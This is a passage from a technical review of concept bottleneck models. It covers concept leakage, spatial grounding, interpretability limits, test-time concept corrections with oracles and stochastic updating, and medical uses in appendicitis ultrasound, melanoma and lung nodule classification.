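In real data, correlated concepts make the problem worse. Raman and colleagues prove that a model can predict a concept accurately from other concepts alone. Suppose there are s clues, each of them another concept taking a particular value. Each clue is present with probability at least β, and when it is present, it gives the wrong answer about the target concept with probability at most α. A predictor that uses only these clues then has an error of at most:

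α + (1 − β)ˢ

If the clues occur independently, the second term limits the chance that none of them is present. With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the bound is 0.02 + 0.028, or just under 5%, so a model could be more than 95% accurate on "grey tail" without using the tail.

Such shortcuts are more likely when a concept is harder to learn than the label it is supposed to explain. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that attributes in the bird data were harder to learn than species. On a precision score where 100% is perfect, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. The gap is probably exaggerated, because a simple linear classifier predicted the attributes from general-purpose image features, while the species score came from a model trained for that task. The result still casts doubt on the idea that a network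 must recognise the attributes before it can recognise the bird.

If correlated or inaccurate labels cause the problem, better data should help. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* using pictures of three playing cards, where each concept was a particular card. When the pictures contained many combinations of cards, 70% to 80% of the positive influence on most concept values came from the correct card. For a network trained without concept labels, the figure was 30% to 40%, close to the one-third expected by chance.

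When each type of poker hand always consisted of the same three cards, most concept values no longer depended mainly on the right card. The two, three and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so nothing in the training data showed which name belonged to which card. The exceptions included the four of clubs, which appeared in more than one kind of hand.

When each chest x-ray had its own labels, the saliency maps differed between findings and often overlapped with the areas radiologists had outlined. But even for the best findings, slightly less than 40% of the influence came from inside the outlines. When Furby and colleagues used only x-rays with one fixed combination of findings, the maps for all the findings looked alike.

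A concept bottleneck can learn concept values that match their names, but its architecture does not guarantee this. A match is more likely when the training data show the concepts in varied combinations, which are easy to arrange with playing cards but harder to find in medicine, where one disease often produces several findings at once.

### Tying concepts to parts of the image

One response is to restrict which part of the image each concept value can use. Saralajew and colleagues' model does this strictly, computing each value from a small patch. With the standard species-level labels, the model often used a patch on the head to predict attributes of the wing, body or tail. The restriction showed where each value came from, but it did not make the model use the right part of the image.

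*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) also gives the model the locations of the parts. The model summarises the image features around each of 12 body parts, and an attribute such as wing colour can use only the summary for the wing. Without marked examples, the model located parts hardly better than chance. With the parts marked in about 27 training photographs (0.5% of the total), it located them with roughly three-quarters of the accuracy it reached when every photograph was marked. Its accuracy in identifying species stayed within one percentage point of that of the fully marked version.

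Locating the wing leaves open whether the value also depends on other parts of the image. The image features come from a vision transformer, a network that exchanges information between patches of the image. In the counting network that Huang and Chang studied, a single patch contained the count for the whole image. The features at the wing could likewise contain information about the head, so hiding the wing remains the more direct test.

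*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lets people inspect what each concept means. The model divides an image into parts and matches each part to the most similar of a set of learned example pictures, or prototypes. Each prototype has its own list of concepts, which the model assigns to the matching part. "Brown hair" means, by definition, that some part of the image matches a prototype whose list includes "brown hair".

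A person can read the full table of prototypes and correct it. To test this, the researchers trained the model on pictures of coloured digits, some of them mislabelled, so a prototype showing a 1 might be listed as a 5. Correcting the wrong entries raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting the mislabelled prototypes raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%.

This transparency reduced accuracy only slightly. The prototype model identified 63.4% of the birds, compared with 63.6% for a standard bottleneck model. On photographs of celebrities, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for the standard model. However, the researchers treated each bird photograph as a single part, so that version doesn't link wing attributes to the wing. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but gives a person more pictures to check.

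*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generates copies of an image in which one concept is stronger or weaker. It then marks the regions that change under small alterations and keep changing under larger ones, so a person can check the region marked for each concept.

Models that get their concept scores from a vision-language model have a similar problem. *CHOQOLATE* gives an example in which a cat's "tail" score is high even for photographs showing only the face. When Raman and colleagues ran their masking test on such a model, hiding the relevant part changed the scores by 0.053 and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.052. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports better localisation at similar accuracy after learning one prototype for each concept.

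People can also rate whether a concept's name fits. *Show and Tell* (2025) had 25 people look at the five images that gave a concept its highest values and rate how well the name described what the images had in common. The names in its bottleneck got higher ratings than names given to an ordinary network's units after training. But a "tail" value that responded to cats' faces could get a good rating if the five cats happened to have visible tails.

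### How many concepts people can follow

Even if every value matches its name, a person still has to follow how f uses them all. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. Each person marked which of the listed concepts were present in photographs of scenes, then saw scores for four possible answers, each computed as a weighted sum of the marked concepts. The researchers checked whether the highest-scoring answer was the one the model had given. For comparison, another group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each answer.

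| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and recognised a smaller share of them. The concept lists were better than the example images for predicting the model's answer, but the difference was small compared with the variation between individuals. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, but the standard bird model has 112.

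The participants knew little about machine learning. The researchers suggest that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list in return for a more accurate explanation. A radiologist would presumably also recognise ten knee findings more easily than a layperson recognises ten unfamiliar objects. The study shows that a list of readable names can be too long to use, but it doesn't set a fixed limit for experts.

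*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) reduces the number of concepts behind each prediction by arranging the classes in a tree. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts, and a weighted sum of their values determines the probability of each branch. The score for a class is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, with a learned adjustment. If "animal" has a probability of 0.9 and "cat" has a probability of 0.8 among animals, "cat" gets 0.72 before the adjustment.

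To see why the model predicted "cat", a reader can focus on the concepts along the tree's path to that class. The tree can keep a concept such as "car doors" out of the choice between cats and dogs, whereas in a flat model it can affect every class. Wang and Paschke report the same accuracy as flat models with the same total number of concepts. But an algorithm builds the tree by grouping classes with similar images, and a language model names the branching points, so a reader also has to judge whether the groups and names make sense.

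### What a weighted sum cannot express

A weighted sum is easy to read because a given change in one concept has the same effect whatever the other values are. This also limits what it can express. Suppose a grade should be 2 when a spur and narrowing are both present, and 0 otherwise. The formula a + b × spur + c × narrowing can't produce these grades, because a, b and c must all be 0 to give 0 when neither finding or only one is present, and the grade is then also 0 when both are present. For a yes-or-no label, a cut-off on the sum can express "both" or "at least one", but not "exactly one".

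The limit doesn't always matter. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f in their knee model with a linear one, accuracy was similar as long as nobody corrected the concept values.

*CHOQOLATE* replaces the weighted sum with a Choquet integral, a formula from research on decisions that involve several criteria. For concept values uⱼ between 0 and 1, it is:

C(u) = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ + Σⱼₗ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)]

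The second sum runs over every pair of concepts, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The minimum of two values is high only if both are high, while the maximum is high if either is. With 0.2 for the spur and 0.9 for narrowing, the minimum is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.9. A concept's overall importance is still easy to calculate as its own weight plus half the weights of all the pairs it belongs to.

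The difficulty is the number of pairs. *CHOQOLATE* uses 226 concepts for the birds, which form 25,425 pairs with two weights each. To keep the result readable, it combines the concepts into eight groups, penalises pair weights during training, and uses a second layer of Choquet integrals to get from the groups to the species. With eight groups for 200 species, it was 34.2% accurate, close to the 35.8% of the best competing method with the same limit. It also has no negative weights, so a concept can count against a species only by raising the scores of other species.

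### The model and the world

A person who can follow f may still mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the patient. A concept can have a large weight in f without causing the disease, as in the earlier example of swelling, and a real cause could have a weight near zero if another concept on the list supplied the same information.

Editing the x-ray also differs from editing a concept value. If g partly infers narrowing from bone spurs, erasing a spur from the image changes both the spur and narrowing values, while setting the spur value to zero changes only that value. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating images with and without a concept to find out which concepts affect a model's prediction. This would still not show what causes the patient's condition.

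Koh and colleagues note that a bottleneck model can represent real causal relationships if its developers choose the concepts appropriately, but that it does not need to. A reliable sign of the disease is as useful as a cause for grading an x-ray. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which concepts are causes and which are only signs, and she can't learn this from the weights in f.

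## Correcting a concept at test time

A person who disagrees with a concept value can replace it and have the model recompute the label. Researchers call this an intervention. In the made-up knee model, grade = 0.2 + 1.0 × spur + 1.6 × narrowing. For one x-ray, g returned 0.2 for the spur and 0.9 for narrowing, which gave a grade of 1.84. Suppose a radiologist sees a definite spur on this x-ray and changes the spur value from 0.2 to 1. The narrowing value stays at 0.9, and f computes a new grade of 0.2 + 1.0 + 1.44 = 2.64.

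In general, f receives the person's values for the concepts she has checked and g's values for the rest. A model's intervenability is how much its task accuracy rises as she supplies correct values. In the basic procedure, correcting the spur value does not change the narrowing value, even if knees with spurs usually have narrow joints too. The correction also leaves g unchanged, so g will make the same mistake on the next similar x-ray.

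### Entering "yes" into a model that uses scores

The radiologist can type in a 1 because this f expects values between 0 and 1. Many bottlenecks instead give f the raw score s, which a sigmoid would convert into a probability. No finite score corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so developers need a stand-in value. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

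These stand-ins are somewhat arbitrary. If g has already scored a concept above the 95th percentile, a person who confirms the concept will lower its score. The 95th percentile can also be a poor stand-in for rare concepts. Some attributes in the bird data belong to only ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs, so even with a perfect g, the 95th percentile would fall near the boundary between birds that have the attribute and birds that don't.

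Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to the procedure on more basic grounds. Knowing that a concept is present does not determine its score, because images with the concept can have many different scores. Bayes' rule gives their distribution:

p(s | c) = p(c | s) × p(s) / p(c)

The sigmoid gives only p(c | s), the probability of the concept given the score. The usual procedure tries to invert the sigmoid and ignores p(s), the distribution of scores. Scores often form two clusters, one for images with the concept and one for images without it, and the result can then be far from what Bayes' rule gives. The percentiles do reflect the distribution of scores, but they cover all images instead of only those whose concept label matches the person's answer.

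Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a training loss that pulls each score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. When someone corrects a concept to "yes", the natural value to enter is then 3. In their simulations, correcting many concepts could increase a standard bottleneck's error, and models trained with a weak or moderate version of the new loss gained the most from corrections. But on the animal photographs, all the methods performed about equally well.

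A simpler option is to pass probabilities to f. When Koh and colleagues did this with their joint bird model, corrections worked better, although the model was less accurate before any corrections.

### What perfect corrections achieve

Koh and colleagues tested corrections with an oracle, a program that looks up the recorded true value of any concept, rather than with real radiologists. On the knee x-rays, the oracle supplied findings in a fixed order that they had worked out on the validation data. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error in the grade (RMSE) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. That is a large change, given that the errors of all the models in their original comparison, including the black boxes, were within 0.03 of one another.

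The training scheme affected how much a model gained from corrections. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint models without corrections, but it was the most accurate once all ten findings were corrected. This is because g's estimates differ from the true values. Suppose g returns only 0.5 whenever narrowing is clearly present, and a knee has clear narrowing and no spur. An independently trained f has learned from true values that narrowing adds 1.6 to the grade, so it gives 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 before the correction and 1.8 after it. A sequentially trained f has learned to compensate for g with a weight of 3.2, so it gives 1.8 before the correction, which is right, and 3.4 after it, which is off the scale.

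The same mismatch explains why the error of the joint knee model with λ = 0.01 increased slightly when it was given true concept values. Its f had been trained on values that differed from the findings they were named after, so it was not suited to the true ones.

A linear f gained less from corrections than the three-layer f, even though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. This was true even of independent models, where f is trained on true concept values, so corrected values match what it learned from. The difference has no agreed explanation, and Koh and colleagues left the question open. One possible reason is that radiologists' grades depend on combinations of findings, which a weighted sum cannot express. This limitation would matter little until corrections removed the errors in g's estimates.

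For the birds, the oracle answered questions about 28 groups of attributes rather than all 112 attributes individually. One query about wing colour, for example, covered "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several queries, partly because the researchers chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird. The independent model again gained the most.

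Because most of the knee findings came from a single radiologist, Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say establishing this would take studies with people.

### What the oracle assumes

An oracle makes no mistakes and answers instantly, and it may supply information that isn't visible in the image. Koh and colleagues limited this last problem by correcting a bird's attributes only when the dataset marked the relevant part as visible. They still called their bird results optimistic, because the oracle gave the majority answer for the species instead of describing the individual bird.

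*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) shows how much such details matter. Some researchers enter 0 for an attribute when the relevant part of the bird is hidden. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which g had already predicted every attribute correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But the error rate rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern with its wings out of view still belongs to a species with black wings, so entering 0 for "black wing" counts as evidence against the right answer.

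The majority vote can mislabel even a visible part. Most photographs of black terns in the dataset show black underparts, but a few show white ones. After training on the majority labels, a model may identify a white-bellied tern correctly only if the value for its underparts is "black". An oracle would supply "black" and improve the prediction, but a person looking at the photograph would enter "white" and could make it worse.

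### Choosing which concept to ask about

The main limit on corrections is usually a person's time, so it helps to ask about the most useful concepts first. Shin and colleagues compared several ways to rank them. The simplest starts with the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. Another estimates how much the person's answer would change the label prediction. It recomputes the prediction with the concept set to 0 and to 1, then averages the sizes of the two changes, weighting each by the probability of that answer.

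In the knee example, we can treat the two values as probabilities and measure the size of the change in the grade. A "yes" on the spur has a probability of 0.2 and would raise the grade by 0.8, while a "no" has a probability of 0.8 and would lower it by 0.2. The expected change is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. For narrowing, it is 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.288. The spur ranks first on both expected change and uncertainty, since 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. If the weight of narrowing were 2 instead of 1.6, its expected change would be 0.36, so narrowing would rank first on expected change while the spur would still rank first on uncertainty.

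On the birds, random selection needed 43 corrected attributes to halve the error rate, while selection by uncertainty needed 12. The advantage was smaller when one query answered every question in a group of attributes. Random selection then needed 11 of the 28 groups, and selection by uncertainty needed seven. The group figures are probably closer to the real effort, because a person who looks at a wing can answer every question about its colour at once.

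When a fixed number of corrections must cover many images, it is better to let the number vary by image than to give each image the same number, since easy images may need none. Estimating the effect on the label takes more computation, 2k + 2 runs of f for k concepts, or 226 for the birds. But f is small, so this takes little time compared with an expert's corrections.

No ranking was best everywhere. SkinCon is a set of photographs of skin conditions with concepts labelled by dermatology experts. Ranking by expected change did best on it, but the advantage over random selection was smaller than on the bird images. With sequential or joint training, correcting SkinCon concepts increased the average error with every ranking tested.

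Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine uncertainty, effect and cost in one formula:

priority = α × uncertainty + β × effect on the label − γ × cost

The three weights are tuned on validation data, and the model recomputes the priorities after every answer. The costs matter most when some concepts need an expert. On chest x-rays, a non-expert can spot a pacemaker or another support device, but other findings need a radiologist. Chauhan and colleagues consulted specialists and gave the findings costs of 1, 3 or 10. The full formula performed better than a version that ignored costs, at the same total cost.

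They tested the method on chest x-rays, knees and birds, again using recorded values instead of a person's answers. In the abstract, they report that five queries gave a 5–10% improvement over competing methods, but in the results section they report 20–25% over any fixed order of questions. They also computed an approximate upper limit by using the true labels to pick each question. It was noticeably higher, so better rankings may be possible.

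However, ranking concepts by uncertainty tends to prioritise those that are hard to see. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, the method selects questions about the colour under a bird's tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of its wings, which are folded. They present this as an advantage over a fixed order that covers parts already in plain view. It helps if the person answering has the bird in front of her or knows something the photograph doesn't show, but someone with only the same photograph may be unable to answer.

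Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose combinations of concepts for a person to check, instead of single concepts. They round the concept values to 0 or 1 and train a set of small decision trees to reproduce the outputs of f. Each path through a tree tests up to three concepts. For a given image, the method ranks the paths that the image follows by how much each path's contribution differs between classes. The person then checks the concepts on the highest-ranked paths.

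The trees were less accurate than the linear f before any corrections (75.9% compared with 79.8% on the birds), but they overtook it once the oracle had checked three combinations. On TravelingBirds, the version with changed backgrounds, the trees needed one combination to overtake the linear f and seven to match the accuracy the linear f reached with 30. Three combinations can include nine separate concepts, so these counts are not comparable with those of Shin and colleagues. Part of the gain also comes from the trees receiving corrections as a plain 0 or 1, while the linear f received percentile values instead.

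### Updating related concepts

A yellow bird is likely to have a yellow crown, but in a standard bottleneck, a person who corrects "yellow body" still has to correct "yellow crown" separately. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that raising a standard model's accuracy on the birds from about 68% to 90% took an average of 13 corrections per photograph. They blame much of this effort on treating the concepts as unrelated.

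One solution is to model explicitly how the concepts vary together. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, train g to predict a multivariate normal distribution over the concept scores, which consists of a mean for each score and a covariance for each pair. The covariance is positive if two scores tend to be high together. When a person corrects concept i, the mean of every other score j moves by:

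change in mean of j = (covariance of i and j ÷ variance of i) × change in score of i

(With several corrections at once, the same rule uses matrices.)

To calculate this change, the method needs a new score for the corrected concept. Vandenhirtz and colleagues rejected the percentile stand-ins because a stand-in below the current score would push related concepts the wrong way after a "yes". Instead, they move the score in the direction of the person's answer, to the edge of a 99% confidence region around the prediction. If the variance is 1, the score moves by about 2.58.

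In the knee example, the spur's probability of 0.2 corresponds to a score of −1.39, and narrowing's probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 2.20. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. When the radiologist confirms the spur, its score rises by 2.58 and the mean score for narrowing rises by 1.29, to 3.49. If we ignore the spread around that mean, the probability of narrowing becomes 0.97. The spur enters f as exactly 1, so the grade is 0.2 + 1.0 + 1.55 = 2.75, compared with 2.64 when the correction affects only the spur.

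On artificial data, birds and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes), these models improved faster than standard bottlenecks as the oracle corrected more concepts, and the advantage was clearest after a few corrections. Before any corrections, they were about as accurate as the other models, and they took no longer to run. An earlier method also captures the relationships between concepts, by predicting each concept from those before it, but it took 15 times as long to make predictions. The main technical limit of the stochastic models is memory, because the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) considers it a particular advantage that the model represents the relationships explicitly. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the distribution to variables outside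 the named concepts, which a later section covers.

Singhi and colleagues use a separate small network instead. It takes the list of concept values, including any corrections, and outputs new values for the uncorrected concepts. Developers can add it to a finished model without retraining g or f. The researchers trained it on simulated sequences of corrections, penalising differences between its output and the true concept values. The new values also determine which concept the person is asked about next. Once a person confirms a white wing, for example, the prediction of a white belly becomes more certain, so the next question is about another concept.

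| Goal | Corrections with updating | Corrections without |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: 93.9% accuracy | about 16 | about 24 |
| Birds: concept loss reduced to a tenth | 11 | 23 |
| Animals: 98% accuracy | 12 | 19 |
| Animals: concept loss reduced to a tenth | about 16 | more than 60 |

The bird data suit this method unusually well. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 attribute labels, so each answer narrows down the species and therefore the other attributes. The improvement was smaller on a dataset of celebrity photographs, which had only eight concepts and noisy concept labels.

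Updating has a risk that neither group measured separately. If a radiologist reads the value for narrowing and agrees with it, correcting the spur can still change it, because both methods protect only the values that a person has explicitly entered. The relationships between concepts come from the training data, so for a patient with a spur and a normal joint space, the correction could make the value for narrowing less accurate.

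### Reusing corrections on similar inputs

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory so that people don't have to repeat the same correction. For each input on which the model made a mistake, the memory stores a numerical summary, taken from just before the last layer of g, together with the corrections a person made. For a new input, the system finds the closest stored mistake and applies its corrections automatically if the distance is below a threshold.

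The results depend on how similar new inputs are to those already corrected. In one test, the researchers stored simulated corrections for bird photographs and then presented copies of the same photographs with blurring, noise or changed colours. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the copies that the system matched to a stored mistake, and from 64.8% to 69.1% over all the copies. The conditions were favourable because the memory already held the answer for another version of the same picture. Even so, retraining the model on the same corrections raised overall accuracy further, to 74.7%.

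In other tests, the model classified handwritten digits as odd or even, with the digit itself as the concept. When 95% of the nines were removed from the training data, the memory raised accuracy from 91.2% to 94.0%, while retraining raised it only to 91.8%. When the training digits had misleading colours, retraining raised accuracy from 68.6% to 88.1%, while the memory raised it only to 74.9%. However, updating a memory takes less computation than updating a large network, and a developer can read the memory and delete a correction that turns out to be wrong.

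The memory can also flag inputs that resemble past mistakes for a person to check. On the bird photographs, correcting the flagged ones achieved 75.5% of the largest possible improvement in accuracy. Correcting those where the model was least confident about the species achieved 70.1%, and correcting randomly chosen ones achieved 34.3%.

Steinmann and colleagues assume that all stored corrections are right. This assumption matters more here than in ordinary use, because the system repeats a wrong correction on every similar input until somebody finds it.

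### Which tasks benefit from corrections

With every concept corrected, the models that Shin and colleagues tested made no errors on the birds but still got about 29% of the skin photographs wrong. Real datasets differ in too many ways to show why corrections help with one task and not another, so the researchers generated artificial data and changed one property at a time.

Noise in the input makes concepts harder to predict, which gives corrections more to fix but also increases the number needed. With moderate noise, two corrections halved the error rate. With extreme noise, halving it took 17. With almost no noise, the model made hardly any errors, so corrections were pointless. Missing concepts limit what corrections can achieve. With half of the concepts that determined the label hidden, correcting all the others still left an error rate of about 13%, compared with zero when nothing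 was hidden. Corrections also helped less when members of the same class had different concept values.

The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model on the artificial robot pictures of Skirzyński and colleagues when different sources corrected up to one, three or all of its uncertain concepts. A black box was 88% accurate on the same pictures.

| Concept list | Source of corrections | None | One | Three | All |
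|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right concepts | Perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Exactly the right concepts | Simulated expert, 80% accurate | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Exactly the right concepts | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| List from annotators who saw only some robots | Perfect | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The annotators' list, labelled by a vision-language model | Perfect | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
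| List written by a language model | Perfect | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |

With the right concepts, the model overtook the black box after one perfect correction, but with the annotators' list it never caught up. That list named the six foot shapes that the annotators had seen, but 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. A robot's type was determined by whether its feet were pointed or flat, and the list could not record this for an unfamiliar foot. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

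When other models had written or labelled the concepts, correcting them to their true values made the predictions worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own concept probabilities to 0 or 1 and entered them as if they were corrections. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although rounding had not changed the model's yes-or-no answer for any concept. The model had evidently relied on information in the exact probabilities, which is a case of leakage.

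With the right concepts, most of the benefit came from correcting one of them, whether the robot had knees. Knees affected the robot's type, but g predicted them no better than chance. The researchers then tried a version of the model with the weight for knees fixed at zero, which a developer might reasonably do because both types of robot can have knees. This made the model more accurate before corrections, because it no longer used a value that was pure noise. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the original model. A developer who compared the two versions without corrections would have chosen the one that gained less from a person's help.

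Corrections can also take more work than they save. In the Sudoku task, the model leaves a board to a person when its confidence is too low to meet the 99% accuracy target. Skirzyński and colleagues define the work saved as the share of boards that the model labels minus the average share of the 27 concepts that a person checks. The standard bottleneck saved 79.8% of the work without any checks and 81.9% with up to three checks on each board it had left, a difference well within the variation between runs. When a person checked all 27 concepts on those boards, the model labelled 88.5% of all boards. But it saved only 74.5% of the work, because f still had low confidence on many boards that broke only a few rules. When the pictures were too blurred to read the handwriting easily, three checks raised the work saved from 58.8% to 66.6%.

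The robot results also show what happens when the answers are sometimes wrong. The simulated expert, which was right 80% of the time on every concept, raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% with one correction. Further corrections lowered it to 86.0%, because the expert began overwriting correct values. The language model also answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but its mistakes were concentrated on the knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the concept list was exactly right, the language model's answers slightly lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy. Across that list and the annotators' list, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model achieved 11%. When the researchers swapped only the two sources' answers about the knees, the gains swapped too.

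A model that responds strongly to users' corrections is also harmed more by their mistakes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models whose internal features matched the named concepts more closely gained more from correct concept values and lost more from incorrect ones.

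## What clinicians and other users gain from editing concepts

Most tests of concept editing replace the user with an oracle. Real clinicians have little time, can misread an image and are free to ignore the model. They also make the final decision, so editing may improve the model's label without improving their diagnoses.

A radiologist who uses the made-up knee model can compare each concept value with the x-ray before she accepts the grade, and correct any that are wrong. She can also change a value to see how much the grade depends on it. For the x-ray with a spur value of 0.2 and a narrowing value of 0.9, setting narrowing to 0 lowers the grade from 1.84 to 0.4. Most of the grade comes from narrowing, so she may want to look at the joint space again. If she knows about something the x-ray doesn't show, such as a spur that is hidden at this angle but appeared on an earlier scan, she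 can enter it as long as it is on the concept list.

Editing concepts suits medicine because doctors already describe images in shared vocabularies. Radiologists grade a knee by its spurs and joint space, and they describe a lung nodule by its margin, shape and calcification. Developers can often take the concept list from existing practice, and sometimes the labels from existing records. Findings can also be easier to check than diagnoses. A doctor who doubts a finding of free fluid in a child's abdomen can look at the ultrasound again, but confirming appendicitis takes a laboratory examination of the removed appendix. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, also point out that clinicians cannot justify or contest a recommendation they do not understand.

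### Appendicitis in children

*Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2023) uses the records of 579 children and adolescents admitted to a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, with suspected appendicitis between 2016 and 2021. The records include 1,709 ultrasound images, with one to 15 per patient. The models predict whether the patient has appendicitis, whether the surgeon will operate, and whether the case is severe.

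The bottleneck has nine yes-or-no concepts, including whether the appendix is visible, whether there is free fluid in the abdomen, whether the surrounding tissue is inflamed, and whether the appendix shows a "target sign", a pattern of rings in cross-section. The researchers kept only findings that doctors had recorded before any surgery and that a qualified physician confirmed could be detected on ultrasound.

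A single image rarely shows all nine findings, so the model has to combine several images. One network turns each image into a list of features, a second merges the lists, and g predicts the concepts from the merged list. The second network can average the lists or process them in image order. Processing them in order worked better for most concepts, probably because the images follow the course of the examination, but the predictions then changed if the images were supplied in a different order.

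Marcinkevičs and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the diagnosis, a standard concept bottleneck that used one image scored 0.64, and a version that read several images in order scored 0.73 with sequential training. A black-box model given the same images scored 0.76. A third concept bottleneck, which also used some learned information outside the nine concepts, scored 0.80. The researchers held back only a tenth of the patients for testing, and most scores varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between training runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

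The concept predictions contained many errors for a physician to correct. The sequential model that read images in order scored 0.83 for the visibility of the appendix, but only 0.59 for free fluid and 0.49 for bowel wall thickening, which is no better than guessing.

To test corrections, the researchers replaced randomly chosen concept values with the findings in the hospital's records. No clinician used the model in this experiment. The AUROC for diagnosis rose steadily to about 0.85 as they corrected more concepts. The version with the extra information started higher and gained only slightly. Corrections also improved predictions of whether the surgeon would operate, but had no visible effect on predictions of severity.

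Two details of the data complicate these results. The recorded findings describe the whole examination, so a correction could add information that none of the stored images shows. That is a legitimate use of editing, but it is different from fixing a misread image. Also, only patients who had surgery got a laboratory diagnosis. The researchers labelled the other 345, more than half of the patients, as having appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm wide and one of two standard clinical scores was at least 4. A person editing the concepts could not supply the width, because it is not among the nine concepts, and the model could not measure it, because the researchers had discarded the scale of the images.

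The team also put a version of the model online. A doctor can upload a patient's images and compare each concept value with the values for earlier patients with and without appendicitis. The doctor can also set a concept to 0 or 1 and see the new prediction.

### Skin lesions and lung nodules

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, built a two-stage system that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from ordinary moles without training either stage on the task. First, a vision-language model scores how well each clinical concept fits the photograph, and a cut-off converts each score to a yes or no. A large language model then gives a diagnosis based on a text prompt containing the names of the concepts. A clinician can therefore correct a finding by editing words instead of numbers, and a developer can add a concept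 without retraining.

The researchers used three public collections of skin photographs and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on moles. Their best combinations beat a standard concept bottleneck model by 8% on one collection, 5% on another and 1.5% on the third. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the results further on two of the collections. Each example gave the concepts and correct diagnosis for one of the training photographs most similar to the new one. The examples weaken the bottleneck because the language model receives the diagnoses of similar-looking lesions, which is information about the new photograph that bypasses its concept values.

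Patrício and colleagues simulated a clinician's corrections by replacing every predicted concept with the dataset's annotation. Balanced accuracy improved substantially on all three datasets. But the test corrected every concept at once, so it doesn't show how much a doctor would gain from fixing one or two.

The third system estimates whether a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan, is malignant. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues trained it on LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of scans in which radiologists rated each nodule (*Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, 2026). The model takes as input a small cube around the nodule and a larger cube that shows its surroundings. It predicts eight attributes, including how round the nodule is, how sharp its margin is and whether it has spikes (spiculation).

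The model was 87.3% accurate on held-out patients from LIDC-IDRI, with an AUROC of 0.94. On LNDb, a separate public collection, its accuracy fell to 80.4% and its AUROC to 0.79. Both tests were easier than clinical practice in some respects. The model is given the nodule's location, and the researchers left out nodules that radiologists had rated as intermediate, for which a second opinion would be most useful. The labels are radiologists' ratings rather than biopsy results, so the model learns to reproduce expert opinion about malignancy.

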